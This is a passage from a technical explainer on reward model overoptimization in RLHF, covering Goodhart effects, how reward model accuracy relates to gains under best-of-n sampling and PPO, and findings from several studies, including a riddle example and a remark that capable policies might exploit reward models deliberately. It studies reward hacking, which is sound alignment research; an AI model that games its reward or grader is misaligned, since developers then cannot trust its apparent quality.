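$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \rho^2\,\hat x, \qquad \rho^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

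Here $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and gold reward, and $\rho^2$ is the share of any proxy gain that also appears as gold gain. If quality and error have equal variance, that share is one half. An answer can score high because it is good or because a large error raises its score, and choosing high-scoring answers selects for both in proportion to their variances. Gao and colleagues, who prove the formula, call this effect *regressional Goodhart*, a term from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of ways that optimizing a measure can fail. The formula also holds approximately for non-normal error that stays within a narrow range.

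One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 sampling against a small proxy model returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 sampling returned an answer about a tornado stirring up debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single prompts are erratic, and the formula describes only the average over many prompts.

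The correlation $\rho$ also determines accuracy. Take two answers to the same prompt, and consider the difference between their gold rewards and the difference between their proxy scores. Both differences are normal, with correlation $\rho$. Geometrically, they behave like the shadows that a random direction in a plane casts on two axes separated by the angle $\arccos\rho$. The two shadows have opposite signs, so that the reward model ranks the pair wrongly, with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. The accuracy against noiseless labels is therefore

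$$a = \tfrac12 + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}, \qquad \rho = \sin\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big)$$

For best-of-$n$ sampling, let $e_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for $n=4$ and 1.77 for $n=16$. A perfect scorer raises gold reward by $e_n$ standard deviations, and an imperfect one raises it by $\rho\,e_n$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and gold scores. Noise widens the spread of proxy scores by a factor of $1/\rho$, so the proxy score rises by $e_n/\rho$ gold standard deviations, and the gold gain is $\rho^2$ times that. At 70 percent accuracy, best-of-16 raises the proxy score by 3.00 gold standard deviations and the gold reward by 1.04, and the difference of 1.96 comes from selecting responses that the proxy overrates.

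| Accuracy on noiseless labels | $\rho$ | Share of proxy gain that is gold gain, $\rho^2$ | Gold gain from best-of-16, in standard deviations | Candidates a perfect scorer needs for that gain | Candidates needed to match a perfect scorer's best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.80 | about 3 | about 12,000 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1.04 | about 4 | about 450 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.25 | about 6 | about 100 |
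| 80% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 1.43 | about 8 | about 42 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.68 | about 13 | about 20 |

At 70 percent accuracy, best-of-16 gains about as much as a perfect scorer's best-of-4, a modest loss for a reward model that gets three pairs in ten wrong. Making up the loss by sampling takes many more candidates, because $e_n$ grows very slowly. A 65 percent scorer needs about 12,000 candidates to match a perfect scorer with 16, which raises the KL divergence from the reference policy from 1.8 to 8.4 nats. With an inaccurate reward model, the policy therefore has to move much further for the same gain, into answers that the reward model's training data covered less well.

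### Reading published agreement rates through the formula

The table assumes that labels always name the answer with the higher gold reward. Human labels are noisier, so published agreement rates understate $\rho$. The same kind of model can correct for this by assuming that each labeler judges an answer by its gold reward plus a personal error. If $\lambda$ is the correlation between a labeler's impression and the gold reward, two labelers agree with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\lambda^2)/\pi$, and the reward model matches a labeler with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho\lambda)/\pi$.

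InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, which gives $\lambda \approx 0.81$. The reward model agreed with them 72.4 percent of the time, which then gives $\rho \approx 0.80$, so about 0.64 of any proxy gain would be real. Without correcting for label noise, the estimated share would be only 0.42. On noiseless labels, this reward model would score about 80 percent.

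The conversion also requires that the test pairs be random draws from a single policy, which benchmark pairs are not. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top reward models agree with 94 percent of the preferences in the first RewardBench. On random pairs, that rate would mean $\rho^2 \approx 0.96$ and almost no loss. But the paper points out that the benchmark assumes one answer is always better, while a policy often has to choose among equally good answers, where any difference in score is error.

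For the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", the reward model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, got −18.8. The paper separates the ability to rank better answers above worse ones, which ordinary accuracy tests mostly measure, from *specificity*, the tendency to score equally good answers alike. On this prompt, with gaps of up to 3 points counted as ties, Skywork V1 scored 83 percent on ranking and 25 percent on specificity.

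### Why this model has no peak

With independent normal noise, $\rho$ does not change as $n$ grows, so gold reward keeps rising with $e_n$. Low accuracy reduces the gain at every $n$ but does not cap or reverse it. Gao and colleagues likewise conclude from their formula that if regressional Goodhart were the only effect, gold reward would always rise with proxy reward. In their experiments it rose and then fell, so some assumption of the independent-noise model must fail.

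*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the decline in gold score mainly to *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimization pushes answers outside the range of the reward model's training data, where proxy and gold scores are less closely related. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns to favor length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps.

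Accuracy on ordinary answers can be almost unaffected by such errors. Suppose a reward model is 70 percent accurate, except that one answer in 10,000 has a defect that earns it an enormous score although its gold reward is 3 standard deviations below average. Only about one random pair in 5,000 contains such an answer, so measured accuracy changes by at most 0.02 percentage points. A best-of-16 sample almost never includes one, and average gold reward rises by 1.03 standard deviations. The gain peaks at about 1.56 standard deviations near $n = 400$. At $n = 10{,}000$, a defective answer is selected 63 percent of the time, and average gold reward is 1.06 standard deviations below its starting point. If the defect appeared in one answer in a million, measured accuracy would be almost the same, but best-of-10,000 would gain about 2.2 standard deviations.

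The shape of the error distribution therefore matters as well as its variance. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat the proxy as true utility plus error and call an error *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the error is independent of utility and both are light-tailed, utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that utility has no upper bound. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more utility than the reference policy, because the highest scores come from huge errors.

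To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores on 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normal, and a search for adversarial texts found none that combined a large reward with a small KL divergence. This suggests light tails, though they examined the scores and not the errors themselves. They also note that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality. Length, for example, goes with quality only up to a point. If errors depend on the answer in this way, quality can still peak and then fall under optimization, even with a light-tailed reward model.

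### Ten reward models with flipped labels

The noise model implies that accuracy alone determines the gain. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well accuracy predicts the outcome. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, to train ten reward models on the same mixture of public preference data, about 112,000 pairs with 7,052 held out. Before training each one, they flipped a different share of the labels. Each larger set of flips included the smaller ones, so two training sets with 5 and 15 percent of their labels flipped would disagree on 10 percent.

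Each of the ten models then took a turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs. The researchers optimized the same Llama model against each reward model in two ways: best-of-1,280 sampling, and PPO without a KL penalty. Test prompts came from RewardBench, which has 2,733 distinct prompts. They compared outcomes using the *normalised drop ratio*:

$$\mathrm{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

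Here $J$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ is the policy optimized against the proxy, and $\pi_{\text{gold}}$ is the policy optimized directly against the gold reward with the same settings. A higher ratio is better, despite its name. The ratio is 1 when optimizing against the proxy raises the gold reward as much as optimizing directly would, 0 when it leaves the gold reward unchanged, and negative when it lowers it. In the normal-noise model, best-of-$n$ would give a ratio of exactly $\rho$ for any $n$, so ranking reward models by accuracy would also rank them by outcome.

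The actual order was similar but not the same. These are the correlations between accuracy on RewardBench and the normalised drop ratio:

| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman (agreement of rank orders) | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson (closeness to a straight line) | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Kendall (concordant minus discordant pairs) | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the policy trained on the most accurate model | 0.633 | 0.517 |

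A mean reciprocal rank of 1 would mean that the most accurate proxy always produced the best policy. A value of 0.5 means that its policy typically ranked around second. Wen and colleagues suggest that accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n better because best-of-n stays closer to the initial policy and is more stable.

The PPO figures are not precise to three decimals. The main experiment used no KL penalty and found a Spearman correlation of 0.610. An appendix repeats the experiment with the same reward models and varies the KL penalty, and with the penalty at zero the correlation was 0.484. Differences of about 0.1 between conditions could therefore be due to chance. The 90 pairs are also not independent, since they come from only ten reward models.

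Reward models with similar accuracy produced different outcomes. When the model trained on unflipped labels was the gold reward model, gold reward hardly fell as best-of-n sampling moved further from the initial policy, as the normal-noise model predicts. When the gold reward model was instead trained with 15 percent of labels flipped, gold reward fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies. Wen and colleagues also plotted the relationship between accuracy and $\rho^2$ expected under the normal-noise assumptions, which they computed numerically, and found outliers under best-of-n sampling.

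Gao and colleagues had reported weak evidence for the opposite view. They hypothesized that two reward models with equal loss on held-out data would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of the model size and data used to reach that loss, and their results were roughly consistent with this. The two findings are partly compatible. Gao and colleagues trained every proxy on clean labels from the same gold model, so their proxies probably made similar kinds of mistakes. Wen and colleagues also varied the gold model, so reward models with the same accuracy made different mistakes.

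Wen and colleagues' ten reward models shared an architecture, a starting point and most of their labels. In a less controlled test, the researchers compared the RewardBench accuracy of open reward models with GPT-4o's ratings of the answers those models selected in best-of-32 sampling. More accurate models again tended to select higher-rated answers, but models of similar accuracy again led to different results.

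### Reward models that differ in more than their labels

The correlation was weaker still when the reward models came from different developers. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models, chosen to cover a wide range of benchmark scores. A separate reward model supplied the gold reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, the standard error of each correlation is near 0.3, which is too large for any single correlation to distinguish a moderate relationship from none. The researchers found similar trends with a second set of prompts, a second gold model and a GPT model as judge.

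Their explanation starts from how policy-gradient training works. In the simplest case, the push that an answer $y$ receives is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $r(y)$ is its proxy reward and $V$ is the policy's current average proxy reward. If the policy almost never gives an answer, $\pi(y)$ is near zero and a wrong score has little effect. If the wrong score is below $V$, training pushes the answer down, which does no harm unless the answer was among the best. A test set counts errors of both kinds in full.

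Some reward model errors can speed up training. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy choosing among a best answer with reward 1, a mediocre answer with reward 0.8 and bad answers with reward −1. When the mediocre answer was initially much more likely than the best one, training on the correct rewards shifted probability to the mediocre answer and stalled there. Training on a proxy that wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1 shifted probability directly to the best answer. The proof covers a simplified policy with exact gradients, and training on the correct rewards would also reach the best answer eventually.

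The paper proposes another measure, *harm-aware accuracy*, which does not count a wrong ranking as an error when every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations with the gain also stayed below 0.4. Other factors contribute to the remaining gap, such as the variance of the reward model's scores, which also affects how fast a policy can learn.

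*R-Align* (2026) reports a starker case with two generative reward models, which are language models that judge answers by writing out an assessment. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had comparable accuracy on three benchmarks. When each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. One comparison cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that comparable benchmark accuracy does not guarantee comparable results.

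### The claim that moderate accuracy is best

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that raising accuracy can hurt. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, they trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers varied how long they trained these reward models, which gave accuracies of 49 to 69 percent for relevance, 64 to 77 percent for factuality and 44 to 70 percent for completeness. They then ran PPO with each reward model and scored the resulting answers with three independent reward models.

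Chen and colleagues found that a reward model of moderate accuracy produced the best policy on all three tasks and at all three policy sizes. For relevance and factuality, the moderately accurate reward models also gave higher average rewards than the most accurate ones. They suggest that the most accurate reward models overfit, which makes the policy generalize less well.

The design allows other explanations. The independent evaluators were 69.6, 77.8 and 70.9 percent accurate, almost the same as the most accurate reward models in training. They are therefore weak stand-ins for gold reward, and a policy could look worse because it moved away from the evaluator's mistakes. The researchers also looked for the best result across many reward models and training lengths. Even if all the reward models were equally good and the results differed only by chance, the best result would usually come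 from a model other than the most accurate one, because there were many others.

Accuracy was also tied to the number of training steps, which changes the size and spread of a reward model's scores. PPO stopped when the KL divergence passed a threshold, so training against a reward model with larger scores could stop sooner, with a different balance of gain and drift. Separating accuracy from scale would require rescaling all the reward models' scores to the same spread. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one data set, one family of policies and one reward-model architecture. The study is evidence against choosing a reward model by accuracy alone, but it doesn't establish that accuracy causes harm.

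### Accuracy after the policy has moved

A reward model's measured accuracy depends on which answers it is tested on. *Off-policy accuracy* is measured on answers from other models or the reference policy, while *on-policy accuracy* is measured on answers from the policy being trained. The two can differ a lot by the end of training.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build this into their definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. Under that definition, a reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with true reward on what a base policy does, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy had. In a traffic simulation, average vehicle speed was a reasonable proxy for short commutes under ordinary driving, but the correlation broke down when the researchers trained self-driving cars to maximize speed. They found the same pattern in a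 language model trained on preferences. The $\rho$ in the table above is also a correlation under the reference policy, and it does not constrain the scores of answers that this policy almost never gives.

The one direct comparison gives mixed evidence that testing accuracy on fresh samples helps. Wen and colleagues rebuilt their test set with answers from the Llama model they were about to optimize. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and outcome under PPO was 0.648 (±0.047), compared with 0.610 for the original test answers, but under best-of-n it fell from 0.753 to 0.644. Because the new answers came from the policy before optimization, the experiment did not test accuracy on answers from the optimized policy.

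In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues ranked many answers to each prompt by gold reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the preferred answer came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, it predicted the outcome best when the preferred answer ranked high and the rejected one came from the middle. PPO pushes the policy further than best-of-n does, so it matters more whether the reward model can order the better answers.

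On-policy accuracy can fall even when the reward model has not changed. In the normal-noise model, a reward model with 70 percent accuracy is only about 62 percent accurate on pairs of best-of-16 winners, even though best-of-16 selection has raised gold reward by a full standard deviation. Accuracy falls because the winners all have high proxy scores, which lie closer together and are less informative about which answer is better. This resembles the summarization result from the previous section, where the reward model agreed with labelers less often on summaries from a policy trained on human feedback. Labelers' agreement with each other dropped even more, so the result does not show that the reward model had become worse relative to people.

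Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, describe a sharper version of this problem for graders that check one of several requirements. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, success required both a boxed answer and success on the rest of the problem. They measured the grader that checked for the box by AUC, the probability that it scores a random success above a random failure. Training raised the share of boxed answers from 42 to 98 percent and more than doubled overall success, while the grader's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, barely above chance. The grader still recognized unboxed answers with 99.5 percent accuracy, so it had not deteriorated much. Almost none of the remaining failures were format failures, so the audit tested the grader on mistakes it was never meant to detect.

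A grader that checks its condition perfectly has an AUC of $1 - q/2$, where $q$ is the share of failures that already meet that condition. As $q$ went from 0.16 to 0.96 on GSM8K, the AUC of even a perfect format grader would have dropped from 0.92 to 0.52. Cieślak and Łubiński also show that retraining the grader on fresh samples can make it worse, because those samples contain few examples of the failure it has to recognize.

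Their formula applies only when developers audit a grader for one requirement against overall success, so it does not cover a reward model that scores overall preference and is tested on overall preference. The formula carries over to reward models only when they combine several narrower scores. The change in the mix of test cases does affect ordinary reward models, as the best-of-16 calculation shows. A drop in on-policy accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless developers also measure how often people agree with each other on the same new pairs and whether people prefer the new policy's answers to the old one's.

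## What happens as best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning push harder

An agreement rate measures a reward model's accuracy before anyone optimizes against it. In their synthetic experiment, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the judge and called its score the gold reward. As optimization increased, the gold reward rose and then fell along a smooth curve, whose shape differed between best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

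### How the experiment worked

The setup follows InstructGPT. The prompts are instructions of many kinds, and the initial policies are GPT-3 models with 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the labelers' demonstrations. InstructGPT's reward model supplies the gold reward. The researchers used its scores to compare 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers and held out 10 percent of the comparisons for testing. The proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers excluded two smaller ones that did little better than chance.

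The obvious way to measure best-of-n sampling is to run it many times and average the gold scores of the selected answers. That wastes most of the samples. Gao and colleagues used a better estimator from WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answers questions by browsing the web, and OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains how it works. Draw $N$ answers to a prompt and rank them by proxy score from worst to best. The answer at rank $i$ wins a group of $n$ if the other $n-1$ members all rank below it. Averaging over every possible group of $n$ gives

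$$\hat R_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,R_{(i)}$$

where $R_{(i)}$ is the gold score of the answer at rank $i$. With four answers and $n = 2$, the top three get weights of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, from lower to higher rank. One batch of samples therefore gives estimates for every $n$ up to $N$.

The researchers ran reinforcement learning using PPO with mostly default settings. They set the KL penalty to zero in all the main runs because a penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward in a separate test.

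Reward models have arbitrary zero points and scales, so before comparing scores, the researchers shifted every model's scores to make the initial policy's average zero and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. They also rescaled each proxy so that its predicted probabilities matched the gold model's confidence as closely as possible, which made the gap between proxy and gold scores meaningful.

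### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence of the optimized policy from the initial one. The square root is a natural choice because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. Moving a 50/50 policy to 60/40 costs 0.020 nats and moving it to 70/30 costs 0.082, about four times as much for twice the shift, so $d$ doubles. The curves that fitted best were

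$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy. The coefficients depend on the reward model's size and training data. The fitted $\beta$s are unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ in the training objective.

For best-of-n sampling, $\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}$ is the initial slope of the curve, and $\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}$ measures how quickly the curve bends down. Under the previous section's model of independent normal noise, the gold gain is $\rho e_n$, and the ratio of $e_n$ to $d$ stays between 1.29 and 1.33 as $n$ goes from 4 to 1,000. The curve would therefore be almost a straight line, with a positive $\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}$ and a $\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}$ near zero. The measured $\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}$ shows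 how far real reward models depart from that model.

In the reinforcement learning formula, $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the gold gain at a KL divergence of 1 nat, since $\log 1 = 0$. The formula's slope at the origin is infinite, which cannot be right, and Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails there. They tried replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$, which gives a finite slope, but this version extrapolated much worse. A power of $d$ also gives a finite slope but requires another coefficient, and the best fits had a small exponent, which makes the power law nearly the same as the logarithm. The logarithm describes the data well, but no theory explains it.

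### Where gold reward peaks

The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling,

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - 2\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\,d = 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; d^* = \frac{\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}}{2\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}^2}{4\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}}$$

For reinforcement learning,

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} = 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; d^* = e^{\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}/\beta_{\mathrm{RL}} - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\,d^*$$

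One chart in the paper is meant to show predicted peak gold scores for best-of-n sampling, but the formula in its caption, $\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}/2\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}$, is the distance at which the peak occurs, not its height. Doubling the scale of the gold reward would double the peak score, but it doubles both coefficients and so leaves their ratio unchanged. The caption is the same in the version that Gao and colleagues published at a conference in 2023. Because the caption alone does not establish whether the chart plots heights or distances, it is safer to compute peak scores from the fitted coefficients.

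In an example with invented coefficients, best-of-n sampling has $\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{bon}} = 0.25$, and reinforcement learning has $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} = 0.6$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}} = 0.24$. Reinforcement learning then improves more slowly but reaches a slightly higher peak, which matches the pattern in the paper.

| KL divergence (nats) | $n$ needed for best-of-n | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
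|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | about 150 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 10 | about 60,000 | 0.66 | 1.02 |
| 16 | about 24 million | 0.00 | 1.07 |
| 20 | about 1.3 billion | −0.53 | 1.08 |

The gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.0 standard deviation when $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats. (The formula in the caption would give a gain of 2.0.) Best-of-16 already reaches 90 percent of that peak, and the best-of-n gain falls to zero at 16 nats. With reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at 1.08 standard deviations, at about 20 nats.

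Whatever the coefficients, a best-of-n policy falls back to its starting quality at twice the peak distance (four times the peak KL divergence), and a reinforcement learning policy does so at $e$ times the peak distance (about 7.4 times the peak KL divergence). The reinforcement learning curve is also flatter around its peak. In the example, gold reward stays within 8 percent of its maximum between 10 and 40 nats, so a developer who stops slightly too early or too late loses little reward.

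Overshooting is nevertheless much easier with reinforcement learning. Without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ doubles when the number of steps doubles. With best-of-n sampling, KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In the example, raising $d$ from 2 to 4 requires increasing the number of samples for each prompt from about 150 to 24 million.

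### An advance prediction

Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats. They then tested it on new data up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats, and the curves fitted to the earlier data extrapolated well. For reinforcement learning they ran a weaker test on existing data, fitting the curve to the low-KL part and checking it against the rest.

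The advance prediction extrapolates less far than the sample counts suggest, because sixty times as many samples raise $d$ by only 30 percent, from 2.43 to 3.16. Gold reward can still change a lot over that range, so the prediction is a real test. With the invented coefficients, the gain would fall from 0.95 to 0.66.

The researchers could not fit the proxy scores as well as the gold scores. The proxy scores looked linear in $d$, but a linear fit did not work well, and curves fitted at low KL divergence underestimated the proxy scores at high KL divergence. Gold reward, which developers normally cannot see, was therefore easier to predict than the proxy reward they monitor during training.

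### A single riddle

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. One prompt in the paper was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and Gao and colleagues list the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected at each $n$ from a 1.2-billion-parameter policy. The previous section quoted two of these answers, and the whole series looks like this:

| $n$ | Selected answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
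|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling remarks about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado full of debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 and 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as $n$ grows, since adding candidates cannot lower the maximum. From $n = 10$ to $n = 100$ it nearly quadruples, while the gold score drops from 0.48 to −0.34. Best-of-n sampling selected the right answer at small $n$, then replaced it with a sentence about a tornado as $n$ grew. The proxy gave its lowest score to the rambling answer and higher scores to complete sentences that mention holes, water or movement. A plausible explanation is that it had learned what answers to such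 questions sound like, which helps it distinguish rambling from a complete sentence but doesn't help it solve a riddle.

The gold score recovers after $n = 1{,}000$, so this prompt does not follow the average pattern. At the end, the gold model scores the pothole higher than the sponge, the riddle's correct answer.

### Larger reward models

To isolate the effect of reward model size, Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons. For best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed with reward model size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}$ fitted every size, and only $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ fell as reward models grew. These changes were smooth and approximately logarithmic in the number of parameters.

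The fitted curves share the same $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}$, which is the gain in gold reward at 1 nat, so they all pass through the same point there. A 3-million-parameter reward model and one a thousand times larger would raise gold reward equally over the first nat and then diverge. The main benefit of a larger reward model is that the policy can be optimized further before quality falls.

The reinforcement learning peak is sensitive to $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ because its formula contains the exponential $e^{\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}/\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}-1}$. If $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ in the invented example falls by a sixth, from 0.24 to 0.20, the peak moves from about 20 nats to about 55 and its height rises from 1.08 to 1.48, a gain of 37 percent. The same proportional cut in $\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}$ would raise the best-of-n peak, whose formula has no such exponential, by only 20 percent. The exponential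 also magnifies any error in the fitted coefficients, so predictions of reinforcement learning peaks far beyond the measured range deserve little confidence.

### More comparisons

The researchers varied the amount of training data mainly with a 12-million-parameter reward model, but for best-of-n sampling they tried every combination of data amount and model size. More data gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, though the coefficients changed less regularly with data than with model size.

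With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size had barely lower loss on held-out pairs than a model that gives every pair even odds ($\log 2 \approx 0.693$). Above this threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not need substantially fewer comparisons to reach the threshold. Gao and colleagues warn that this may be a quirk of their setup, since it contradicted some other results inside OpenAI.

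A small training set also means few training steps, so the threshold might have come from too little training rather than too little data. To separate the two, the researchers trained some reward models for four passes over 2,000 comparisons and others for one pass over 8,000, which takes the same number of steps. The loss was 0.686 after one pass over the 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass over the 8,000. The three extra passes did not change the gold score, while the larger set raised it substantially. The small reward models lacked information about the gold model's preferences, which repeating the same comparisons could not supply.

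### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a reward model with 12 million parameters and against one with 3 billion. The larger policy started with higher gold reward and gained less. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's mistakes sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same for both policies.

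Their tentative explanation treats preference optimization as updating a prior. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. A larger policy starts from better probabilities, while the factor and its errors depend only on the reward model. The researchers used no KL penalty in these runs, but they argue that the result would be equivalent in their setting.

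This result comes from only two policy sizes, so it shows little about much larger policies. The policies also came across the reward model's errors by chance. Gao and colleagues expect a different result if policies become capable enough to exploit their reward model deliberately.

### Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence

At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning has improved the true objective less than best-of-n sampling, and has also overoptimized less. In *Measuring Goodhart's law*, OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of around 10 nats in tasks such as summarization before the true objective started to fall. Best-of-n sampling would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same divergence.

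Reinforcement learning reaches higher KL divergences than best-of-n sampling before quality falls, but this does not show that it is safer. KL divergence counts every change in the policy, including changes unrelated to reward. If training happened to make a policy write "big" where it used to write "large", the KL divergence would rise and neither reward would move. Best-of-n sampling only chooses among answers that the initial policy already writes, so almost all of its KL divergence comes from selecting for a higher proxy score. PPO builds each policy on the one before it, so changes unrelated to reward accumulate. A KL divergence of 10 nats therefore represents less optimization under PPO than under best-of-n sampling, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods.

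Theory suggests that best-of-n sampling is an efficient way to raise a proxy reward model's score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the policies that get the highest possible win rate for a given KL divergence from the reference policy, where a win means a higher score than a fresh answer from the reference policy. Best-of-n came very close to that limit in the paper's examples. Its win rate is at most $n/(n+1)$, or 80 percent for best-of-4 and 99.9 percent for best-of-1,000. But the score in this analysis comes from the proxy, so raising it efficiently improves answers only as far as the proxy tracks quality. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* likewise argues that the effectiveness of best-of-n sampling depends critically on the proxy reward model.

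Efficiency in KL divergence also differs from efficiency in computing. A policy trained with reinforcement learning generates one answer to a new prompt, whereas best-of-n sampling generates $n$ answers every time. For small amounts of optimization, the extra computing can be worthwhile. OpenAI found that best-of-4 significantly increased human preference for WebGPT's answers, and that best-of-64 beat the reinforcement learning version. The second comparison is not entirely fair, because best-of-64 also visited many more websites.

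### Comparing the methods at equal proxy reward

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. That makes sense, since both methods directly increase proxy reward. Early on, though, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n sampling, and its gold reward later peaked higher.

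The proxy score is a more useful measure than KL divergence for developers who switch between best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, but scores from different reward models lack a common scale. The researchers could compare them only because they had gold labels for calibration. A team working with human votes would first have to recalibrate each reward model on held-out comparisons.

The choice of optimizer affected the gain to some extent, since reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward than best-of-n sampling with the same reward models. But gold reward eventually fell under both methods, and a better reward model delayed the fall for both.

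### Whether the KL formula for best-of-n is exact

The horizontal position of every best-of-n result depends on the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which Gao and colleagues took from the summarization project. It comes from a short calculation. Let $u$ be the share of the reference policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ answers has the largest of $n$ such values, which has density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

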